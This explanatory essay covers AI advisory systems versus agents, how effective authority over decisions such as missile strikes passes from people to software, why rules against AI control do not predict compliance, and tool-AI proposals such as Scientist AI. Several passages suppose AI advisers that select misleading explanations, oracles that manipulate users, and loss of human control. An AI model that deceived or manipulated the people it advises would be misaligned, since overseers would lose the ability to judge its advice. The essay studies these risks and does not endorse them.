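# Whether humans would hand decisions over to AI, and why a rule against it does not settle the matter

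## What does it mean for an AI to advise and a human to decide?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems give information or recommendations to a person, who then decides what to do, while others act on their own output. A bank's software can score a loan application for a clerk or refuse the loan itself, and military software can propose a target to an officer or fire on it. Many people hold that AI should only advise when the stakes are high, and above all that it should never control a weapon. Some of them infer that an AI that only advises is safe.

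The inference assumes that the person who receives the advice is the one who decides. How far that holds depends on the arrangement. Economists studied this question in firms, and engineers studied it in automated machinery, well before anyone asked it about modern AI.

### One decision, six steps

In a strike on a rocket launcher, for example, software might search drone video and intercepted signals, pick out an object that looks like a launcher, and show an officer a proposal to hit it at specific coordinates with a specific missile within twenty minutes. The officer then approves or refuses. Most people would say that the officer decided, although the decision involves at least six pieces of work and software can do most of them while the officer still gives the approval.

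| Step | In the strike example | What software can do while the officer signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather information | Collect video, signals and old reports on the area | All of it |
| Frame the options | Cut thousands of objects down to three candidate targets | All of it; the officer sees only the three |
| Recommend | Put one candidate on top, with reasons | All of it |
| Choose | Approve or refuse | Nothing: this is the signature |
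| Execute | Launch the missile and steer it | All of it, once the officer approves |
| Stop | Abort when a bus drives up | Abort on its own sensor data, alongside the officer's own abort button |

Engineers have long distinguished advising from deciding. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies similar reasoning to permissions. It ties authority to particular actions, so an actor may be allowed to recommend but not to approve, or to stop but not to start.

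A flight-simulator experiment shows how much a computer can decide before a human makes the final choice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and hit targets. In the fully automated condition, the computer located the target, identified it and released the weapon with no input from the pilot. In the partly automated condition, the computer still located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release. Someone who asked only who released the weapon would count the partly automated condition as a human decision, although the computer had already identified the target.

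### What to call the arrangements

An advisory system is an AI that gives information or recommendations and is technically unable to carry them out itself. A rule against acting is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, and that a written restriction works only where procedures and technical controls enforce it. Military and civil organisations use the term "decision-support system" for software that proposes targets, scores or options to a person who formally decides. The program that put the launcher on the officer's screen is a decision-support system.

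An agent, by contrast, carries out actions towards a goal without a person performing or approving each one. Some software falls between advisory systems and agents. It carries out actions, but a person must approve each one, an arrangement called a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can stop it. A scale devised by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. In the revised version on PetroWiki, the petroleum engineers' reference site, the computer at level 5 chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless the human disapproves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

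An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone may not qualify, because a person may do all the aiming. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet A News explained in 2026. The US Defense Department's definition, in its Directive 3000.09, is similar and explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

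The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch. On a natural reading, it also includes the missile in the strike example, because an officer who approves a proposal has, on paper, selected the target. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person may exercise that judgement without manual control, by deciding earlier how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

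The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches "in the loop" only roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. It adds that people often use "meaningful human control", which requires substantial control and not just nominal approval, interchangeably with weaker phrases. The official wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

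### Formal and effective authority

All of these definitions depend on who has the right to do what. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from "real" authority, which is actual control over the outcome. Real authority, which others call effective authority, shows in whose judgement prevails when two parties disagree.

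Their model has a superior and a subordinate in a firm. (They call the subordinate the "agent", meaning someone who works on another's behalf, not an AI agent.) The subordinate investigates a set of possible projects and with probability *e* learns what each would yield. The superior also investigates, and learns the same with probability *E*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she fails and he succeeds, she does best to approve his proposal, since a blind choice could turn out far worse. So with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, he has effective authority without formal authority.

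Suppose the software produces a usable proposal 90 per cent of the time, and that in a quiet month the officer has an hour for each proposal and forms her own view in 80 per cent of cases. The software's judgement then settles 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of them. If in a busy month she has three minutes for each and forms her own view in only 10 per cent of cases, the software's judgement settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, even though the regulation, her rank and the approval form haven't changed.

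A superior need not be careless to approve a subordinate's proposal without checking it. In the model, she keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is the value to her of the best project and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. This expression shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) and as his aims come closer to hers (higher α), so she gains less from checking. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior approves more without checking when she oversees too many matters or has too little time before the decision loses its value.

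The model needs to be applied with care when the subordinate is software. Much of it concerns motivation. People who expect their boss to overrule them put less work into finding good projects, and this is the main reason Aghion and Tirole give for delegating. But overruling a target-recognition program does not make it perform worse. A more strategic AI might behave differently, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early application of the model to AI, raised the question of how such a system's beliefs about what the human knows would affect its incentive to share information. The part of the model about information carries over to software more easily.

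The second difference, which matters more for weapons, is that a subordinate's proposal in the basic model never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, whereas a strike on the wrong vehicle does. Aghion and Tirole address such a case in a footnote. If one of the projects would do harm and the subordinate can supply verifiable evidence, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the evidence rules that project out. The model therefore does not support an officer's decision to sign without such evidence. She may be relying on the system's track record, which can be reasonable, or she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence.

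Effective authority can also move at the framing step, before the officer has read anything. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) describes this formally. The system surfaces a subset of the admissible actions, and a person can veto only what is in that subset. The officer can refuse all three candidate targets, but she cannot approve an option the software left out, such as waiting until the launcher has moved away from the houses, unless she thinks of it herself. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applied Aghion and Tirole's distinction to managers who use language models and similarly concluded that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Park argues that decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement" once proposals arrive in a form that suits a busy manager, with plausible reasons attached.

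Some of that judgement may belong to the machine's vendor rather than to the manager or the machine itself. Park compared versions of Meta's open-weight Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The tuned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances in the prompt justified it. This suggests that a person who defers to a system may be deferring to choices its vendor made earlier, although the scenarios were artificial and concerned management, so they don't measure how targeting software behaves.

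### Three ways a handover can happen

A handover happens when effective authority passes from people to an AI, whether or not formal authority passes too. It can happen through an explicit decision, gradual habit or a change of default.

In an explicit handover, someone with the authority to do so permits the system to act. A commander might sign an order that lets the software engage any launcher it finds in one valley until dawn. Such decisions usually leave a record. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials review the autonomous weapons covered by Directive 3000.09 before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

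Explicit permission can stop short of full delegation. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate starts without approval and the superior can halt the work afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She therefore intervenes only when the mistake would harm her more than halting would. This is close to having a human on the loop, and it makes a right to stop weaker than a right to approve, even for an attentive supervisor. If aborting a strike wastes a scarce missile, an officer will abort one that is clearly wrong but may let a doubtful one proceed.

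The Pentagon has begun to consider a move of this kind. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April without public disclosure. In them, the Pentagon says that humans currently initiate actions and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the quoted passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and the official was describing the present.

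People can hand decisions over to software by habit, without anyone ordering it. The officer checks her first fifty proposals against the raw video and finds them sound. By the two-hundredth she reads only the summary, and after a year only the headline. No one can name the day the software began to settle the outcome. A high approval rate does not prove that it has, because a careful officer with a good system would also approve nearly everything. How she handles the bad proposals matters more. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warned that the count misleads when subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be overruled. A better test might be whether the officer could have refused on good grounds. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections,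 ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it.

Changing the default alters what happens when a person does nothing, or how hard it is to disagree, even though the recommendations stay the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that use the same software. In one, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and staff must justify overriding them. Employees there can follow a recommendation without trusting it, because the rules require them to.

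For the officer, a mild version would be a form on which she has to give a written reason only when she refuses a strike. A human would still approve every strike. Moving from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale breaks that rule. At level 5, a strike needs her approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects, even if she is asleep, overloaded or cut off by jamming.

### Handover and loss of control

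Writers on AI risk often call the outcome they fear "loss of control", and most of them mean that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and finds that it seldom defines control itself. The paper proposes that a party is in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where those goals would not have come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise whatever they did. Achieving goals takes a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, much like the steps of the strike. Control also comes in levels, and one party may have it while another does not.

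On this definition, handover and loss of control do not always occur together. If an army wants to destroy launchers and spare civilians, but its officers repeatedly sign faulty proposals from its software, it has lost some control even though the software never violated an instruction. An army that lets a reliable system choose which launchers to strike, and can still change the system's instructions or withdraw it, has handed over many decisions but may have as much control of the campaign as before.

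## Does a rule that AI must never decide tell us whether people will let it?

Armies and firms can hand decisions over to software by order, by habit or by changing a default, even when a rule forbids it. Whether people will follow the rule is a question about behaviour. People often confuse it with whether the rule is right, partly because they use the same sentence, "AI must never control weapons", both to say that it would be wrong and to predict that it won't happen.

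### Four things "must never" can mean

Someone who says that AI must never control weapons may be stating a moral norm, that letting AI control weapons would be wrong whoever did it and whatever they gained. She may be proposing that governments prohibit it. She may be predicting that nobody will ever allow it. "Must" is an odd word for a forecast, but people slide easily from "that must never happen" to "that's never going to happen". Or she may be using the sentence as a premise in a safety argument, and leaving a danger off her list because AI won't have access to weapons.

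Only the forecast that people won't let AI decide, and the safety argument that assumes it, depend on what people will do. If a general gives a program control of a missile battery tomorrow, the forecast is false and the safety argument loses its premise. The norm that AI must never decide could still be right. A ban could still make sense too, since legislators ban theft without expecting it to stop, although how well a ban would work does affect whether it is worth having. So a person can consistently hold the norm and predict that people will break it.

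The mistaken inference runs as follows:

1. AI must never control weapons.
2. So AI will never control weapons.
3. So we can ignore the risks that would arise if it did.

The step from 1 to 2 is invalid because people can break a norm, as some do when they drive drunk. For 2 to follow, we have to add that everyone who could hand control to an AI will obey the norm for as long as the AI would be dangerous. That is an empirical claim about a great many people over a long time. A widely held norm is some evidence for it, because people often do what they think is right, but it is weak evidence that all of them always will.

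A more careful arguer would claim only that the chance of a breach, multiplied by the harm it would do, is small enough to ignore. That may be true of some systems, but she would need to estimate the chance, and she can't get that estimate from the rule.

She also needs to say what counts as obeying the rule. An officer who signs strike proposals without reading them still complies with a rule about formal authority. If the safety argument depends on human judgement, the premise that people will comply has to be about effective authority, which is harder to verify than a signature.

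Many people who forecast handover think it would be a disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert views by what their holders predict. One group expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. A third expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the existing order. Among those who predict a loss of control, some imagine a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative, while others imagine a gradual handover in which people cede control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles.

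### Professor Procrastinate

A forecast can't refute a norm, but it may affect what someone ought to do now. Philosophers call this the debate between actualism and possibilism. Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, devised the standard example in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known version in 1986.

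In their version, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and finish it very late or never. Nothing outside him would prevent him from writing it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, the next best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it. Should he accept?

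The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines possibilism as the view that a person is obliged to do something if and only if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over her life. The professor can accept and then write the review, so possibilists think he ought to accept. Actualists compare what would happen after each choice. If he accepts, the review will be badly delayed or never written. If he declines, the editor can ask someone else. Actualists therefore think he ought to decline.

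Both answers have awkward consequences. Under actualism, the professor seems able to shrink his duties by being lazy, since a more diligent colleague in his position would have to accept. Under possibilism, he ought to take the step that will lead to the worst result, even though anyone who knew him could predict it. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, accepted that he ought to accept-and-write but denied that he ought to accept. They therefore had to reject a standard principle in the logic of obligation, that a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each of them. Rejecting it may be justified, because it lets them describe the ideal course and also advise a man who won't follow it.

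The following application of Jackson and Pargetter's Procrastinate case to AI is not part of the debate they started. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an entry in the philosophy index PhilPapers, lists three features of such cases. The person could do something well, do it badly or refrain. Doing it well would be best, refraining second best and doing it badly worst. If she did it at all, she would in fact do it badly. For a laboratory that could build a very capable advisory system, doing it well means building the system and keeping it to advice, and doing it badly means building it and later letting it act.

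If the laboratory would later let the system decide, perhaps because a customer offered enough money, the match is close. A possibilist would tell the laboratory to build the system and keep it advisory, while an actualist would tell it not to build the system at all. A laboratory that answers every worry with "but we should only let it advise" is relying on possibilism.

More often, someone else would make the later decision, such as a customer, a new owner or a defence ministry. Possibilism then helps the laboratory much less, because a possibilist counts the outcomes that the agent herself can bring about, and the laboratory can't make a future minister's choices for him. Its options include installing technical barriers and writing contract terms, but whatever the minister would do in spite of them is part of the laboratory's circumstances. When the builder and the later user are different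 people, actualists and possibilists should therefore agree that the forecast matters.

Both views, as philosophers usually state them, assume that there is a fact about how a person would act in any situation. The paper *Probabilism* proposes a third position, meant to fit the view that freedom requires an open future. Whatever the laboratory thinks about freedom, it has to work with probabilities, because nobody knows for certain what the minister would do. Suppose a system that stays advisory is worth 10 units, not building is worth 0, and a system that someone later allows to act does 40 units of harm. If the chance of handover is *p*, the expected value of building is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, so building is better than not building only if *p* is below 20 per cent. If the harm is 990 units, *p* has to be below 1 per cent.

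These values are invented, and zero is the wrong value for not building if a rival would build the same system anyway. The calculation still shows why "it must only advise" can't settle the laboratory's question, because the answer depends on *p*, and even a very small *p* may be too large.

### Ten organisations over ten years

A forecast that AI will *never* control weapons is wrong if even one organisation allows it in any year. Small chances add up quickly across many organisations and years. Suppose each of ten organisations has a 5 per cent chance per year of handing over some important class of decisions, if it hasn't already. Over ten years, that makes 100 opportunities for a handover. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 per cent.

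| Yearly chance for each organisation | One given organisation within ten years | At least one of the ten, if independent | Expected number of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1 |

These rates are illustrative, not estimates of how any army or firm behaves. At a yearly rate of 1 per cent, each organisation would probably keep to the rule for the whole decade, but at least one breach among them would still be more likely than not. To bring the chance of any breach below 10 per cent, each would need a yearly rate of about 0.1 per cent.

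The calculation assumes that the organisations decide independently of one another, but real organisations buy from the same vendors and watch the same wars. Suppose instead that in any year either all ten hand over or none does. At the 1 per cent rate, the chance of at least one handover in ten years falls from 63 per cent to 9.6 per cent, the same as for a single organisation, but all ten would hand over together. At the other extreme, if no two of them would ever both hand over, the chance rises to about 96 per cent, the sum of the ten separate chances. The expected number of handovers is about one in all three cases.

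Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the chance of at least one handover. If the organisations share a yearly rate that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance falls to about 47 per cent. If the organisations act independently until one hands over and the rest then copy it, the chance of a first handover stays at 63 per cent, but more handovers follow.

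How much one handover matters depends on what is handed over. A state that lets software launch missiles may put people in far more danger than a company that lets software set delivery routes. The "at least one" figure is appropriate when a single breach could do intolerable damage. For milder harms, the expected number of breaches is more useful. Neither figure accounts for organisations that hand decisions over, regret it and take them back.

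### What people approve of and what they expect

Polls on autonomous weapons mostly measure approval. In late 2020 Ipsos, polling for campaigners against these weapons, asked people in 28 countries how they felt about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. About 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. People could have answered "opposed" whether they were certain that armies would use such weapons within five years or certain that they never would, so the result is evidence about the norm but little evidence about whether armies will follow it.

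People who tell a pollster in peacetime that AI must never decide may also make an exception for their own side in an arms race. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans supported developing autonomous weapons significantly more when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

The closest large source on expectations is a survey of specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", and its definition began with "Delegating by humans of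 key decisions to AI systems". The definition also covered AI systems making decisions that diminish human control, with the possible result that people feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled".

Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed expertise in, and 127 of the 272 did so for this one. Each spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

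Even with the pragmatic efforts, experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Loss of human agency was not one of them, so its average was between roughly 5 and 10 per cent. One panellist rated this risk at 10 per cent without new safeguards and 5 per cent with them, arguing that low-cost controls seldom affect gradual disempowerment.

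These are probabilities of harm, but they also imply something about the probability of handover. A catastrophe that results from delegating decisions can't happen unless people delegate them. An expert who gives that catastrophe a 5 per cent chance must think the delegation at least that likely, and may think it almost certain but usually harmless. The inference is loose, because the definition covers more than delegation and an expert may have been thinking mainly of another part of it.

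The levels also need some discounting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They also warn against adding the risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, but that doesn't mean they thought at least one catastrophe was likely. The survey didn't measure that combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated.

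Unlike the Ipsos poll, the Delphi study asked about "should" and "will" separately. The experts rated how responsible different parties are for addressing each risk, with responsibility defined partly as how far a party *should* take the lead. Developers of general-purpose AI and government bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, concludes that relying on developers' voluntary action is not enough, since a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. The team therefore assigns responsibility to parties it doesn't trust to act on it unprompted. The study doesn't show how likely they are to act, because the experts rated harm within each scenario and never said which scenario they expected.

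### Does forecasting a breach make it more likely?

Some people would rather nobody published such forecasts. They argue that if enough experts say handover is coming, governments will prepare for it, and their preparations will bring it about. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will.

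The mechanism is plausible for weapons. Two rival commanders might each be willing to keep human approval of strikes as long as they think the chance that the other has dropped it is below 30 per cent. Both currently put that chance at 20 per cent. A respected institute then publishes a forecast of 40 per cent. The forecast is too high at the time, but both commanders believe it and drop the approval step, so a month later it is too low.

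The objection is right about some forecasts. It is a reason to be careful about what to publish and how, but it doesn't make the assumption that people will follow the rule any more accurate. A safety analyst who keeps her estimate private still has to use it. If she assumes perfect compliance to avoid encouraging breaches, she will leave out the safeguards needed if someone breaks the rule.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. An army that expects its officers to start approving strike recommendations without reading them can audit the officers before that happens. Much depends on the form of the forecast. If each side is told that its rivals will act regardless, each has a reason to go first, but a conditional forecast gives people a reason to change the conditions. In the Delphi study, for example, the experts gave competitive races between AI developers or states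 about a 17 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe without new safeguards, and about 7 per cent with pragmatic efforts. Readers who believe both estimates have more reason to make those efforts than if they had seen only the first.

Predicting that people will break the rule also does not excuse them for breaking it, even if everyone does. To think otherwise is to repeat the original mistake in reverse, by inferring what is permissible from what will happen. One Delphi panellist avoided this mistake in a comment on overreliance, a neighbouring risk on the list. The panellist predicted that organisations that buy AI systems can and will ignore effective ways of preventing overreliance, and have incentives to do so, but said that they will be responsible if they do.

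Under actualism, Professor Procrastinate should decline to write the review because of his own laziness, so the view may look like a more respectable form of the excuse. But even for an actualist, his habit of delay doesn't excuse leaving the review unwritten once he has accepted, because writing it is then plainly the better choice.

Predictions about other people are different, because they can change what it is sensible to do. A minister who learns that a rival is about to automate its air defences may have to reconsider her own, and she then needs to consider seriously whether automation gives a real military advantage. But if she argues that her own ministry is bound to hand over decisions sooner or later, and so may as well start now, she is predicting a choice that she can make herself.

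## Why would an AI that only gives advice be safe?

A minister who wants her officers to keep making the decisions could buy only AI systems that advise, and none that act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a serious argument for this approach in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue goals and wanted to find goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the simpler option of building an AI that had no goals and only displayed its conclusions.

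### Google Maps and two instruction sets

Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores many possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he doesn't like the route, he can change a setting or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the program isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick him.

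He then described tools and agents as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent's second instruction is to execute A. The tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. In the strike on the launcher, the software could compute the same scores in either case, then either fire the missile or show the officer a proposal.

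Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least a human's breadth of ability. People could also read a tool's reasoning before anything happened. Researchers who wanted to eventually build an agent could give a tool the goal they had in mind and see what it recommended.

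Karnofsky claimed only that a tool would be far safer than an agent. Someone who infers that an advisory system is safe, full stop, needs more premises than he stated:

1. The system affects the world only through what it shows people.
2. Nothing in the system selects what to show for its effect on the reader.
3. The reader can tell good advice from bad before acting on it.
4. The reader is free to refuse, and does refuse bad advice.
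5. If many people follow advice that is good for each of them, the combined result is acceptable.
6. Nobody later connects the system to something that carries out its advice.
7. Therefore, the system causes no serious harm that a person didn't knowingly accept.

The best point in this argument is that a disaster with an advice-only AI usually takes two failures, a misleading system and a careless reader, whereas with an agent one may be enough. A competent reader may catch misleading advice, and a system with no reason to mislead will still give a careless reader mostly honest answers.

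The sixth premise predicts how people will behave, and Karnofsky's own account shows why that prediction could easily be wrong. If programmers can replace "execute" with "display", they can also change it back. He considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals, and replied that security measures should be used to stop anyone launching an unsafe agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that economic competition will favour agents anyway.

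### Later designs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle may have goals, so its builders would also try to confine it. According to Gwern, Bostrom worried that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky had already insisted that his tool was different from an oracle, because it would have no motives and nobody would need to confine it.

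Whether a tool has no goal depends partly on what counts as a goal. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested that Google Maps has the goal of arranging the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route. That goal is harmless because it concerns only what the screen shows. A goal about where the user ends up would be more worrying, because a program could pursue it by displaying something false.

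The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected very capable AI to consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text or checking a circuit design. Some of these services would act rather than only advise, and Drexler relied for safety on no single system having broad, long-term goals. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark used "tool AI" even more broadly, for AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, which could include a self-driving car. He argued that such tools could provide most of what people want from AI without a race to build AGI.

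The proposal closest to Karnofsky's is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that would explain its data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, support research on building smarter AI safely, or act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm. As a guardrail, it would do more than advise, because the surrounding system would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit people had set.

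Karnofsky assumed that ordinary software has no motives. Bengio's team doesn't think developers can assume the same of current AI, which learns from human writing and then from people's approval of its answers. They worry that this training produces goals nobody specified. So they want to design the training to produce an AI without goals, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

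Their design has two main parts. The first is how the dataset records statements. If someone writes on a web page that an AI should resist being switched off, the dataset records that they made this claim, and the system's task is to explain why they did. The second is a rule, which the authors call "consequence invariance", that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

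They then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Suppose a disaster would require the system to understate a danger in twenty separate answers. If each answer had a one in ten chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of all twenty would be one in a hundred billion billion. Training that rewarded outcomes could favour all twenty errors together, but training that ignores outcomes gives no such push. (The numbers are only an illustration. The paper proves a general bound under assumptions about how training behaves.)

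A guardrail then compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. It measures each risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If the probability of harm is 1 per cent when the system doesn't answer and 2 per cent when it does, the log-odds differ by about 0.70. If the limit is 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

The twenty errors may not be independent, though. The proof measures danger by what an ideal reasoner could infer from the data, and that reasoner would miss a hazard in every answer if the data contained no trace of it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They give requirements for the step that labels claims as claims, but no finished algorithm.

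As of mid-2026, Scientist AI is a formal argument and a research programme. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on top of the predictor. It adds that LawZero's researchers are working on such extensions, so even a group committed to AI without goals plans to go beyond advice.

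### Can the reader judge the advice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky within weeks in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious one or that it would spare its builders the hard problems. He pointed out that most software acts without asking anyone, and that people overlook such programs because they never see them at work. A car, for example, applies stability control without asking the driver for permission.

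His more important objection was that the system's explanation may not help the user judge its advice. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. In both cases the user is free to refuse the advice, but she has no good way to decide whether she should.

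Defenders can reply that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In a better example, from Yudkowsky's own discussion of the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed decades to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, but a child can check a solution by turning the cube. A laboratory could also make the protein and look at its shape, but it would have to test separately whether the protein was safe.

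The answer to the officer's question is harder to check. To confirm that an object is a launcher and that nobody is sheltering beside it, she may need the same video and signals that the software has already sifted, but she has only twenty minutes. She could instead investigate a random sample of proposals thoroughly and leave the rest unchecked. If 1 per cent of proposals are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in 10,000 is bad, the chance is about 1 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but it is likely to miss a rare error, however serious.

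Another reply is to require the system to explain itself in terms the user understands. Yudkowsky objected that somebody then has to specify what makes an explanation good. If the system scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it may select a false one that leads the user to the right action. For example, an officer might approve justified strikes faster if the screen always said that the launcher was about to fire, whether or not it was. If the system scores explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs end up, it may select a prediction that comes true because the user believes it. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient hears that his disease is certain to kill him, despairs and dies.

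These problems arise only if the program searches for the explanation with the best effect. Karnofsky's tool would apply a fixed procedure for displaying results, much as Google Maps draws a blue line, and Scientist AI would report a probability. But a fixed procedure still has to leave things out. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may omit the one drawback that matters to the people reading it. A screen that shows the launcher, the missile and the time remaining may have no field for a clinic next door, even if nobody intended to leave it out.

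Several independent advisers could help here, and both Bostrom and Drexler considered having AI systems check one another. Suppose each of three systems fails to mention a serious drawback in 10 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 per cent of cases. But suppose half of each system's failures come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because their makers used the same training data. Then all three miss it in about 5 per cent of cases, roughly fifty times as often. A buyer would therefore need to know how the systems fail as well as how many there are, and how they fail is harder to find out.

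### When the adviser is trying to persuade

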